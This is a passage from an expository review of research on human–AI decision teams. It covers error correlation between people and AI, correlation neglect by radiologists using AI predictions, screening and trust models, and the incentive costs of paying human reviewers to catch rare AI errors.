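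The exception for probabilities of 0 and 1 has a practical use. If a calibrated agent is certain, nothing that anyone else knows can change the answer, so following that agent is always safe. An organisation could therefore make one party the default decision-maker and let the other override only obvious errors. A probability of 95% is not enough, because an agent can be right in 95% of the cases where it is that confident and still be wrong in most of those where the other party disagrees. Human reviewers are also sometimes wrong when they feel certain, so it is worth checking how often their overrides are right before relying on this arrangement. The break-even condition earlier depended on the same quantity.

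The theorem is about what a strategy can guarantee, so a strategy that fails in some contrived setting may still do well in most real ones. The theorem also covers only yes-or-no answers scored by accuracy. If the team instead reports a probability and is scored by squared error, averaging is reliable in the theorem's sense.

Peng and colleagues identify two ways round the problem. The first is for the parties to err independently, as Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 assumes. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. But a person and an AI may err together because they share information (the overlap, λ) or because some cases are hard for both, so their independence can't simply be assumed. The second is to have data on how the parties behave jointly. In the 76-case example, past records would show that a split of 70% to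 20% always means "yes", and a team that knew this would make no mistakes. Teams can also use such records to train rules for deciding which cases a person should handle.

### How much correlation costs

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that learns from human and AI judgments of the same images. It assumes that each party has a hidden score for every possible label, and that the score for the correct label tends to be higher. The person's and the AI's scores for the same label have correlation ρ. The AI outputs its scores as probabilities, while the person gives only a chosen label and a confidence of low, medium or high. From images with known answers, the model estimates ρ and how each party's reports relate to its hidden scores. It then calculates the most probable label for each new image.

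Let u and v measure how far the person's and the AI's scores for the correct label stand above those for wrong labels, in standard deviations. The strength of the combined pair is

r = √[(u² + v² − 2ρuv) / (1 − ρ²)]

For a choice between two labels, accuracy is Φ(r/√2). Putting in the 85% person and the 90% AI gives the best accuracy that anyone could reach by combining their scores:

| Correlation between scores | Best team accuracy |
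|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% |
| 0.33 | 92.5% |
| 0.60 | 90.7% |
| 0.81 | 90.0% |

Even with no correlation, the pair is well below the perfect arbiter's 98.5%, because the scores do not always show who is right. At a correlation of 0.81, the ratio of u to v, the person adds nothing. Above that, accuracy rises slightly again, because the weaker party's score then mostly reflects shared noise that a statistical model can subtract. A person weighing the AI's advice is unlikely to be able to do this.

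Steyvers and colleagues define "complementarity" in their own way, as a human-AI pair beating both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This requires r for the mixed pair to exceed r for each of the others. To test the condition, they collected 28,997 classifications from 145 people, who sorted 4,800 distorted images into 16 categories, and compared them with the output of five standard image-recognition networks. The correlations used for the predictions, which approximately match the fitted ones, were 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks. The mistakes of people and networks therefore differ enough to be useful, but the gap in accuracy between the two still has to be small. For example, suppose there are two labels and the person is right 80% of the time. With those correlations, the person is a better partner for an AI than a second AI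 only if the AI is right less than about 88% of the time. If the person's and the AI's scores were uncorrelated, that limit would be about 98%.

Confidence reports were useful when the statistical model corrected for each party's typical errors on each label. On the most distorted images, human-AI pairs were right 74.8% of the time when the model used both parties' confidence and made this correction, compared with 63.6% when it used only their labels and made no correction. The model combined judgements made separately, and the participants never saw the networks' answers. The study therefore shows how much complementary information was available, but not whether a human reviewer could use it.

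### Being better at different things

A single correlation across all cases can hide a pattern in which the person is better at some kinds of case and the AI at others. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, divide cases into kinds, called regimes, and assign the person and the algorithm an average loss in each. When the person uses the algorithm, their loss in each regime is between these two, depending on how much weight their own judgement gets.

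In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease, and the loss is the number of grades they are off by. Half the patients are type 1 and half are type 2. The doctor's judgement gets a weight of 0.25 for type 1 patients and 0.75 for type 2 patients.

| | Doctor's loss | Algorithm's loss | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smaller differences:* type 1 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
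| type 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| *Larger differences:* type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor, the algorithm and the weights are equally good on average in both halves of the table, but only the second pair beats the algorithm. When the algorithm is better on average, the general condition for complementarity is

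(average human loss − average AI loss) × average weight on the human < Cov(weight on the human, AI loss − human loss)

The left side is the increase in average loss from listening to the weaker party, and the right side is the reduction from listening to that party on the right cases. The increase is 0.125 in both halves of the table. The reduction is 0.10 with smaller differences and 0.175 with larger ones, so the second pair beats the algorithm by 0.05. It follows that complementarity cannot occur if one party is at least as good as the other on every kind of case, or if the person gives the algorithm the same weight everywhere. If the weights in the first half were instead 0.9 and 0.1, so that the doctor relied on the algorithm in the wrong cases, the average loss would be 0.79, worse than either alone.

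The human and the AI can still complement each other when they find the same cases hard. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which the doctor's loss is 1.48 on type 1 cases and 0.02 on type 2, while the algorithm's is 0.53 and 0.47. Both do worse on type 1, but the doctor does far better than the algorithm on type 2. With the same weights as before, the combined loss is again 0.45.

Complementarity also leaves some patients worse off. It requires at least one kind of case where the person is better than the algorithm, and giving the algorithm any weight in those cases makes results worse than the person's own. In the second half of the table, the average error for type 2 patients rises from 0.35 to 0.46 when the doctor starts using the algorithm. If the types correspond to ethnic groups, for instance, the overall average can improve while results for one group get worse.

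The framework of Donahue and colleagues assumes that the combined loss always lies between the human's loss and the AI's. It therefore leaves out the gain from averaging two noisy estimates of the same quantity. The average can be more accurate than either estimate, even on a single kind of case, as in the model of Steyvers and colleagues. The framework suits a reviewer who chooses between two answers better than one who blends two estimates.

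### When nobody knows how good the AI is

People often use an AI on a new kind of task, for which no joint data exist yet. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask when someone in that position can be sure of benefiting. The benefit they study is augmentation, not complementarity.

In the basic model, a person and an AI each forecast some quantity, with normally distributed errors. The person knows how the two forecasts relate to each other, since comparing them is easy, but does not know how closely the AI's forecasts track the truth. If the person knew this too, the AI would help whenever its forecasts contained information that the person's did not. Without that knowledge, the person needs a rule that improves on their own forecast under every possibility they consider plausible.

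Such a rule exists if the person can assume that the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat positively related to the truth and that the person's and the AI's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The person shifts their forecast a little in the direction of the residual, which is the part of the AI's forecast that their own forecast does not predict. Negatively correlated errors guarantee that this is the right direction, because when the person's forecast is too high, the AI's tends to be too low.

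With positively correlated errors, a disagreement is harder to interpret. Let δ be the smallest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the largest covariance between the two parties' errors. If R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that the person's own forecasts explain, the condition for a guaranteed benefit is equivalent to

γ < δ(1 − R²)

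A person whose forecasts explain a quarter of the variation can tolerate shared error up to three quarters of δ. If the forecasts explain three quarters, the limit drops to one quarter of δ. Better forecasters can therefore tolerate less shared error when they use an AI. In a simulation with an error correlation of 0.8, the cautious rule beat the person alone only when the person's forecasts were noisier than the AI's. Byun and Wilder regard that as a step towards automation, since the AI is then mainly making up for a weak human.

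The researchers measured the correlation between human and AI errors in two sets of real forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The first, ForecastBench, contained 7,383 human forecasts on questions from prediction markets and time series, and the second covered the results of 43 survey experiments in social science. The correlation was 0.963 on ForecastBench and 0.216 on the experiments. The researchers then tried prompts meant to make the AI think differently from people, for example by correcting expected human errors or arguing against the obvious view. The correlation became negative only with the contrarian prompt on the survey experiments, where it fell to −0.338. In that case, combining the human and AI forecasts cut the squared error by about 6% compared with the best forecast from the human data alone. On ForecastBench, combining them made almost no difference with any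 prompt.

The figure of 0.963 probably overstates how much faulty reasoning people and AI share. A forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false beliefs about the events. The cause of the correlation makes little practical difference to a reviewer, since neither forecaster can warn the other of a surprise in either case. It does matter to a developer, because better prompts or training can remove shared misconceptions but cannot make random events predictable.

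### Cancers that both reader and computer miss

Reliability engineers met the same problem with backup systems, which are of little use if they fail when the main system does. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) applies the engineers' methods to breast-cancer screening, where a computer marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for tests. The paper's equations cover patients who have cancer, so a failure is a missed cancer.

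The first model treats the reader and the computer as parallel detectors, either of which can detect the relevant feature. The probability that both miss it is the product of their separate miss rates plus a covariance. This covariance is positive if the X-rays that are harder for the reader tend to be harder for the computer too, even if neither influences the other and their errors on any given X-ray are independent.

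Data from a later analysis, *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013), give an idea of the size of the effect. The paper re-examined a trial in which 50 professionals read 180 X-rays, 60 of them showing cancer, with and without a computer aid. Without the aid, the 44 less discriminating readers missed 10% of the 45 easier cancers and 71% of the 15 difficult ones. The computer failed to mark 18% of the easier cancers and 73% of the difficult ones. If reader and computer errors were independent across the whole set, about 8% of the cancers would be missed by both. If they were independent only within each difficulty group, the figure would be about 14%.

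Strigini and colleagues doubted that the parallel model described what readers do, because a reader may judge a feature differently once the computer has marked it, or pay less attention to unmarked areas. Their second model makes no assumption about these effects. For each class of X-ray, it uses the computer's failure rate and the reader's failure rates when the computer has failed and when it has succeeded. It has the same form as the basic account, with the two reader rates in place of 1 − q and f, but it keeps the classes separate.

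Their worked example uses invented but realistic values:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share in trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share in practice | 90% | 10% |
| Computer fails | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails if the computer fails | 18% | 90% |
| Reader fails if the computer succeeds | 14% | 40% |

The team misses 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice, only because the mix is different. That difference alone also raises the catch rate, the share of the computer's missed cancers that readers detect, from 39% in the trial to 54% in practice.

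Suppose engineers can cut the computer's failure rate to a tenth for one class of cancer. Doing so for difficult cancers lowers the team's miss rate from 18.9% to 17.1%, while doing so for easy ones lowers it only to 18.7%, even though easy cancers are nine times as common in practice. The gap between the last two rows of the table, which Strigini and colleagues call an importance index, explains why. It is 50 points for difficult cancers but only 4 for easy ones, because readers detect most easy cancers whether or not the computer marks them. A designer who wants to help the team should therefore work on cases that are reasonably common and where the reader depends on the computer, even if this improves the computer's own accuracy less.

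However, a large gap does not prove that the computer influences the reader, because the class may mix very hard cases that both miss with easier ones that both detect. The calculation also assumes that readers behave the same way after the upgrade.

Readers do seem to react to the computer, sometimes for the worse. The aid had no significant average effect in the original analysis of the trial. Povyakalo and colleagues found that it raised detection of the easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less discriminating readers, but lowered detection of the difficult cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7) among the 6 most discriminating readers. This later analysis was exploratory, with groups chosen after inspecting the results, but it is a reason to doubt any model that assumes a second detector can only help.

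### Measuring error dependence

The most direct method is to have people and the AI answer the same cases separately, establish the correct answers, and fill in the two-by-two table. People have to answer before seeing the AI's output, or the table will mix shared errors with the AI's influence. Predicting a catch rate in use also requires cases that people reviewed while seeing the AI's output.

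For yes-or-no questions there is a cheaper route. If the two parties disagree on a share D of cases, then

j = (h + p − D) / 2

Someone who already knows both error rates for the same mix of cases therefore needs only the disagreement rate, which can be measured without knowing any more correct answers. In the opening example, D is 22%, so j is (15% + 10% − 22%)/2, or 1.5%. When AI errors are rare, small mistakes in the inputs can greatly distort the estimate. If p is 1%, j must lie between 0 and 1%, and a mistake of one percentage point in the person's error rate shifts the estimate of j by 0.5 points, half of that range.

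Rare errors make the direct method laborious as well, because the catch rate can be measured only on cases where the AI errs. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 AI errors. Finding that many means checking roughly 1,900 randomly chosen cases if the AI errs 5% of the time, 9,600 at 1% and 96,000 at 0.1%. Even reviewers who catch all 20 AI errors in a small sample could have a true catch rate as low as 86%.

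The mammography trial had this difficulty. In the re-analysis, the computer correctly marked only 4 of the 15 difficult cancers, which is compatible with a true rate from 8% to 55%. (The paper gives the total number of correctly marked cancers as 41 in one place and 45 in another.) Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2003) reported that the trial data were not enough to estimate how often readers fail when the computer is wrong, so they ran a follow-up study. Povyakalo and colleagues describe two such studies, which used sets with a large proportion of cancers that the computer had marked incorrectly. Radiologists detected significantly fewer cancers with the computer's help than without it.

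Deliberately collecting AI errors greatly reduces the number of cases people have to read, although someone has to find the errors first. The analyst then has to weight the results to match the real mix of cases. Weighting cannot correct for the more lenient criterion that readers may adopt when a test contains many errors.

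## How reviewers weigh the AI's answer

When a person and an AI make different mistakes, the team can be more accurate than either alone, but only if the person gives the AI's answer the right weight. A common mistake is to treat the AI's answer as independent confirmation when it rests on evidence the person has already used.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. After two, it is 83%, provided the doctor and the AI used separate evidence. If both flags come from the same shadow on the same scan, the second adds nothing and the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who treats the flags as independent will still believe it is 83%, a mistake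 economists call correlation neglect.

### New information minus misuse

Amin and colleagues split the effect of AI advice into two parts:

gain from AI advice = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The gain is the person's average loss when working alone minus their average loss with the AI. The value of the new information is how far the loss would fall if the person used the AI's answer perfectly. It can't be negative, because a perfect user can ignore unhelpful advice. For squared error and some scores of probability forecasts, the penalty is the average distance between the person's decision and the one a perfect user would make. If the loss counts wrong answers, the penalty is the number of extra mistakes.

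The first part depends on the person as well as the AI. A program that reads X-rays may help a novice a lot but add almost nothing for an expert who sees the same things in the image. An AI's test score therefore does not show how much the AI can help a particular reviewer.

### Overlap and its thresholds

Amin and colleagues quantify the two parts by imagining a person and an AI who each estimate a quantity by averaging a set of clues. The clues are equally informative and their errors are independent. An estimate's precision, τ, is one divided by the variance of its errors, so twice as many clues give twice the precision. The person's precision is τ_H, the AI's is τ_A, and τ_0 is the precision of what everyone knows before looking at the case. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has.

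A person with correlation neglect weights these three sources by their precisions, which would be correct if the sources were independent. With T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A, the average squared error is

1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The first term is what the loss would be if the sources were independent. The second arises because the average includes the shared clues twice, once through the person's estimate and once through the AI's, so the errors in those clues count twice. The loss is 1/(τ_0 + τ_H) for the person alone and 1/(τ_0 + τ_A) for the AI alone.

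Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are both 1 and the person already has about two thirds of the AI's clues (λ = 0.67). The person's loss when working alone is then 0.50.

| AI's precision, τ_A | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0.769 | 0.500 | 0.435 |
| Person with AI, neglecting overlap | 0.511 | 0.482 | 0.463 |
| Person with AI, perfect user | 0.491 | 0.455 | 0.427 |
| Value of new information | 0.009 | 0.045 | 0.073 |
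| Penalty for misuse | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

At a precision of 0.3, the AI's advice contains a little information the person lacks, but the harm from double counting outweighs the benefit, so the person does worse with the advice than without it. At 1.0, the person with the AI does better than either alone. At 1.3, the advice still helps the person, but the AI alone would do better than the two together.

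The advice starts to help when the AI's precision passes

(τ_0 + τ_H)(2λ − 1)

which is 0.68 here. The AI alone becomes better than the team when

2λτ_A(τ_0 + τ_A) > τ_H(τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A)

which happens at a precision of about 1.10. Complementarity is possible only between those two points.

When the overlap is below one half, the first threshold disappears and even a very weak AI helps, because most of what it contributes is new. As overlap rises, the two thresholds move closer together, and they meet at an overlap of 1/2 + τ_H/(2(τ_0 + τ_H)), or 0.75 in this example. Above that, the team is never the best choice. The person alone is best until the AI's precision exceeds theirs, and then the AI alone is best.

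A perfect Bayesian, who knows how the two estimates are related and combines them correctly, would never be worth removing. They can always copy the AI's answer, so they cannot do worse than the AI, and they do better if they have information the AI lacks. Even at a precision of 1.3, their loss is 0.427, against 0.435 for the AI. In this model, removing a person helps only if they misuse the AI's answer, though in practice the cost of their time matters too.

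### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The best evidence for this kind of misuse comes from a radiology experiment first released in 2023. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI had only the X-ray. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared every answer with the average opinion of five experienced specialists.

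On its own, the AI distinguished patients with a condition from those without it better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18%, but it didn't bring their answers closer to the specialists' on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the specialists' by 4%.

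The average combines helpful and harmful effects. The AI's predictions helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when it gave a mid-range probability. In either situation, a perfect user would not have done worse with the predictions than without them.

To find out what had gone wrong, Agarwal and colleagues analysed 11,420 judgements from radiologists who had assessed the same patients with and without the AI. They worked in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The version that fitted best was

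final log-odds = 0.26 × AI's evidence + 0.88 × radiologist's own log-odds

A perfect Bayesian would give its own evidence and the AI's a weight of 1 each, counting as the AI's evidence only what it added to their own. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of that weight and appeared to treat it as independent of their own. A model that assumed they treated it this way had a misfit score of 3.3, compared with 29 and 32 for two models in which they allowed for the shared evidence.

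A radiologist who overlooks the fact that the AI's answer rests on shared evidence can adjust their own estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50%, and the AI says 30%. Because 30% is three times the usual rate, the AI's answer seems to support the diagnosis, and the fitted formula predicts that the radiologist will raise their estimate to 59%. But the AI assessed the same image and gave a lower probability than the radiologist did. If past records show that only 35% of patients with this pair of estimates have the condition, the radiologist should have lowered their estimate.

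Agarwal and colleagues estimated that neglecting shared evidence would lead people to update in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. In those cases, the AI's predictions widened the average gap between people's assessments and the specialists' verdict by 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1, whereas a perfect user would have narrowed it by 0.085. In another 25%, the theory predicted that the AI would help, and the gap narrowed by 0.095. Underweighting alone could not produce this pattern, because a person who gives correctly measured evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction.

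The specialists' verdict can differ from the truth about the patient, although the main results held under several other ways of constructing that verdict. The researchers also did not preregister this part of the analysis, and radiologists varied a lot, with 48% of them improving when they had the AI. Still, the experiment used professionals, realistic cases and an AI that outperformed most of the professionals, and it found much of the harm where the theory predicted it. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's predictions.

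### Two mistakes can partly cancel

The radiologists made two mistakes, while the people in Amin and colleagues' model make only one. Those people neglect overlap, but they know exactly how precise the AI is. The model is easy to extend. Let the person multiply the AI's precision by a factor w before averaging, so that w is below 1 for someone who underweights the AI and above 1 for someone who overweights it. The loss becomes

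(τ_0 + τ_H + w²τ_A + 2wλτ_A) / (τ_0 + τ_H + wτ_A)²

The same factor describes a person who is simply misinformed about the AI. If a supplier tested its product on easy cases and reports twice the true precision, w is 2. With the values from the earlier example, the losses are:

| AI's precision | Quarter weight (w = 0.26) | Full weight | Double weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.492 | 0.511 | 0.592 |
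| 1.0 | 0.473 | 0.482 | 0.543 |
| 1.3 | 0.465 | 0.463 | 0.505 |

When the reviewer gives a weak AI a quarter of its proper weight, its advice no longer does harm and instead brings the loss slightly below the 0.50 that the person has alone. As long as the AI has any new information, its advice helps if the reviewer gives it a small enough weight. Giving the AI double its proper weight makes its advice harmful at all three precisions. The first threshold of 0.68 therefore holds only for someone who is right about the AI's precision and wrong about the overlap.

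The weight of 0.26 comes from judgements about probabilities and may not carry over to this setting, but the direction of the effect matters for training reviewers. A manager who persuades reviewers to trust the AI more, without showing them which evidence they and the AI have in common, could make the team perform worse.

### When the overlap changes

Amin and colleagues assume that overlap is fixed for a given kind of work. If developers improve an AI by adding clues drawn at random from a fixed pool, the share of its clues that the person already has will stay about the same from one version to the next. On this assumption, they conclude that the AI alone will eventually be the best choice if people keep neglecting overlap.

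That conclusion also requires the pool to be large enough. In the example, the AI has to reach a precision of 1.10 before it beats the team. If more than about a quarter of the person's information is permanently unavailable to it, such as what a doctor learns by examining the patient, the AI will run out of clues before it reaches that precision.

Overlap can also jump when an AI gains access to a new kind of data, as Amin and colleagues acknowledge. An upgrade that improves the AI's own test results can then make the team worse. Suppose τ_0 and τ_H are still 1 and an AI has a precision of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.4 with a doctor. The hospital then connects the AI to patient records that the doctor already reads, which raises its precision to 1.5 and the overlap to 0.64. The AI's own loss falls from 0.53 to 0.40, and a perfect user's loss would fall from 0.420 to 0.399, but the loss of a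 doctor who neglects overlap rises from 0.430 to 0.442.

In principle, an analyst can estimate λ from cases with known answers, as the slope of the AI's errors against the errors people make before they see its answer. Amin and colleagues leave this to future work. Until someone measures λ for a given job, the thresholds are more useful as a guide to direction than as cut-offs. A buyer can at least ask which of the AI's sources its own reviewers already use.

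### Inferring reliance from behaviour

Agarwal and colleagues could compare judgements made with and without the AI. Most workplaces can't, because the AI's answer appears on the screen with the case and nobody records the reviewer's unaided judgement. A final answer that matches the AI's could therefore mean that the reviewer followed the AI or that they would have given the same answer without it.

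A model can separate the two with some extra data on unaided work. Suppose people answering yes-or-no questions switch to the AI's answer with probability s whenever their own differs. If they would have been right unaided with probability θ, their accuracy with the AI is

θ + (1 − θ)s on cases the AI gets right

θ(1 − s) on cases the AI gets wrong

For example, similar people working unaided might be right on 70% of the cases that the AI gets right. If reviewers who see its answer are right on 85% of them, s is 0.5, because they yield to the AI in half of the 30% of cases where they would have disagreed with it. If unaided people are also right on 60% of the cases the AI gets wrong, the model predicts a catch rate of 30% and a false override rate of 15%. This prediction would be too pessimistic if people hold on to their own answer more firmly when it is right. A more realistic model therefore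 lets s depend on how confident the person and the AI are.

*Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) builds a fuller model in the same two steps. It first uses unaided decisions to estimate how people weigh the features of a case, allowing for differences between people, and then estimates how the AI's help changes those decisions. Such a model shows how much people rely on the AI, but judging whether they rely on it well requires a benchmark. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes using the best possible combination of the person's own prediction and the AI's.

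Reliance also changes with experience. In *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li, Lu and Yin (2023) describe this with a hidden Markov model, in which a person moves between three levels of trust that can't be observed directly. The model predicts a person's starting level from their background and the first case. It then estimates the chances of moving between levels after each case and the chance of accepting the AI's next recommendation. Both estimates use the details of the current case, the stakes, and feedback on the previous decision.

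Li and colleagues fitted the model to the decisions of 245 online workers, who read 20 short profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The AI was right on 15 of the 20. Workers gained 10 points for a correct decision and lost 5 or 20 for a wrong one. They learned the answer immediately. The researchers chose three levels of trust after trying two to six. They then trained the model on four fifths of the workers and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every worker had been in a test group.

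The model predicted whether individuals would accept or reject advice better than all its rivals, including standard machine-learning methods, a model in which people weigh costs and benefits, and a model with a fixed formula for trust. Feedback mattered most, and predictions became clearly worse when the researchers removed it from either part of the model that used it. Higher stakes made trust slightly more stable, raising the chance that it stayed at the same level by about 2 to 4 percentage points.

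Workers' trust did not always respond to the AI's accuracy as one would expect. After accepting the AI's advice, workers at the high trust level were 15 percentage points more likely to stay there if the advice proved right than if it proved wrong. But those at the low level were 23 points *less* likely to rise to the medium level if the advice proved right than if it proved wrong. Li and colleagues labelled the levels by how often people in them accepted recommendations, so "trust" here may just mean a tendency to accept.

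Other models treat trust differently. *When To Seek Help* (2024) models the trust of a person supervising a robot as a hidden state that is either high or low. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) measures trust through ratings from 0 to 10, which people give after they learn whether each decision was right.

A forecast of oversight has to predict acceptance separately for right and wrong answers, because teams whose reviewers have the same overall acceptance rate can have very different error rates. Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time and two reviewers each accept 75% of its answers. The first rejects exactly the wrong answers and replaces them with right ones, so the team makes no errors. The second rejects answers at random, so their catch rate and false override rate are both 25%, and the team's error rate is 37.5%, up from 25% for the AI alone.

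### Why a supervisor may never find out

The workers in Li and colleagues' experiment learned the correct answer after every decision, but a doctor who decides against a biopsy often does not. *Is your machine better than you?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2022) studies a supervisor who learns whether the machine was right only if they decide to act. The supervisor does not know whether the machine is better or worse than they are, and updates their belief as results come in. When the two disagree, the supervisor uses that belief to decide whose judgement to follow.

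Suppose 20% of patients have a cancer, and the doctor orders a biopsy if the probability of cancer is at least 20%. The doctor detects 80% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. A machine better than the doctor would detect 90% of cancers and raise a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, while a worse one would detect 70% and raise a false alarm for 30%. With these numbers, the doctor should follow the machine whenever it is more likely than not to be the better one.

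Suppose the machine is better and the doctor follows it. In 100 patients, it flags 18 of the 20 cancers and 8 of the 80 healthy people. Each confirmed cancer is slightly more likely with a better machine, so it multiplies the odds that the machine is better by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Each false alarm is much more likely with a worse machine, so it divides the odds by 3. The 18 confirmed cancers and 8 false alarms cut the odds by a factor of about 70. Most of the machine's advantage lies in the 72 healthy people it correctly did not flag, and the doctor never checks them.

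The doctor therefore stops trusting the machine and goes back to their own judgement. They now order biopsies for the patients they themselves suspect have the condition, and compare the results with the machine's recommendations. The machine is right for about 29 of every 32 of these patients, so the doctor's trust recovers and the cycle starts again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that the doctor never settles on either view when the machine is better than the doctor and the condition is rare enough. With these accuracy figures, the condition is rare enough if it affects fewer than about 33% of patients.

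When most cases call for action, a supervisor can settle permanently on the wrong answer about which kind of machine they have. Suppose 80% of cases need action, the supervisor's threshold for acting is also 80%, and the machine is the worse kind. A supervisor who follows it acts on 62 cases in 100 and finds that it was right in 56 of them. They never find out about the 24 cases where it should have recommended action and did not. With the accuracy figures above, this outcome is possible when more than about 65% of cases call for action. Between 33% and 65%, the supervisor eventually learns which kind of machine they have.

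These results depend heavily on the supervisor learning only from cases they acted on, which the published version of *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* calls verification bias. A more careful supervisor would also notice how often the machine recommends doing nothing. In the biopsy example, a better machine clears 74% of patients and a worse one 62%. Counting the 74 clearances as evidence would more than offset the false alarms, raising the odds that the machine is better several thousandfold overall. That calculation requires knowing how common the disease is and exactly how accurate each kind of machine would be, which few people know.

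An organisation can avoid the problem by checking what happened in a random sample of cases where nobody acted. In medicine this may mean following patients for months, because doctors can't reasonably order biopsies for people they believe are healthy.

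## Effort, incentives and skill

In the models so far, reviewers make the best use of whatever they notice. But noticing takes effort, and reviewers decide how much to put in.

### What checking is worth to the reviewer

Let e be the effort a reviewer puts into one output, from 0 for approving it unread to 1 for a full check. Effort costs the reviewer c(e) in time and tedium (a different quantity from the criterion c), and it raises the catch rate, q(e). If the reviewer never spoils a correct output, the share of outputs that end up correct is

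1 − p(1 − q(e))

This is the basic account with f set to zero. Suppose the organisation cannot see effort and pays a bonus, w, for every output that turns out correct. The reviewer's expected gain per output is

w[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e)

A little more effort raises the expected bonus at the rate w p q'(e) and raises the cost at the rate c'(e). The reviewer stops where the two rates are equal, so an organisation that wants effort e has to pay

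w = c'(e) / (p q'(e))

The bonus needed to make the same effort worthwhile therefore rises tenfold when the AI error rate falls from 10% to 1%. Reviewers collect the bonus on every output the AI got right, whether or not they looked at it. Effort changes their pay only on outputs the AI got wrong, which are now a tenth as common.

For example, suppose q(e) = e and c(e) = e² dollars, so that a full check catches every error and costs the reviewer $1 in effort. The reviewer then needs a bonus of 2/p dollars to do a full check, which is $20 at an error rate of 10% and $200 at 1%.

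Effort in this example falls smoothly as the bonus falls, but it can also drop suddenly to zero. Suppose reviewers must either check an output properly, at a cost of $1, or not check it at all. With a $20 bonus and a 10% error rate, checking pays only for reviewers who would catch more than half of the errors. A reviewer whose catch rate slips from 51% to 49% would therefore go from checking everything to checking nothing. Vishnoi (2026) shows that such jumps can occur when rational workers choose whether to delegate to an AI and how carefully to verify its work.

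### The contracting paradox

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School formalised a problem they called the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, an organisation hires a person to oversee an AI but cannot observe how carefully the person checks, so it ties pay to whether the work comes out right. As the AI's error rate falls, the pay needed to keep the person vigilant rises in inverse proportion.

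Wharton's research summary *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three rational responses for an organisation, even when a human and an AI together would produce the best outcome. The organisation may limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

The example shows when these responses make sense. Suppose each missed error costs the organisation $1,000. A full check leaves no errors, so the organisation's only cost per output is the bonus.

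| AI error rate | Cost per output with full review | Cost per output without review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $100 | Review |
| 5% | $40 | $50 | Review |
| 2% | $100 | $20 | No review |
| 1% | $200 | $10 | No review |

The organisation stops using review once the error rate drops below about 4.4%. It also has a reason to refuse an upgrade from the 10% AI to the 5% one, because the upgrade would double its costs. Yet in every row, a full check takes only $1 worth of effort and prevents at least $10 of expected harm, so the organisation would always keep the reviewer if it could observe effort and pay for it directly.

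Wharton's summary recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the AI with a 1% error rate made all its errors in a recognisable tenth of cases, its error rate there would be 10%. The organisation could pay the $20 bonus on those cases alone, at an average cost of $2 per output, and review would be worthwhile again.

### Paying for planted errors

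Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero under almost any rule that bases pay on the correctness of outputs. Such rules can include bonuses for high overall accuracy, random spot checks and agreement with other reviewers. The only restriction is that getting more outputs right never lowers pay. For a reviewer who is indifferent to risk, the minimum expected pay grows in proportion to log(1/p), so it only doubles when p falls from 10% to 1%.

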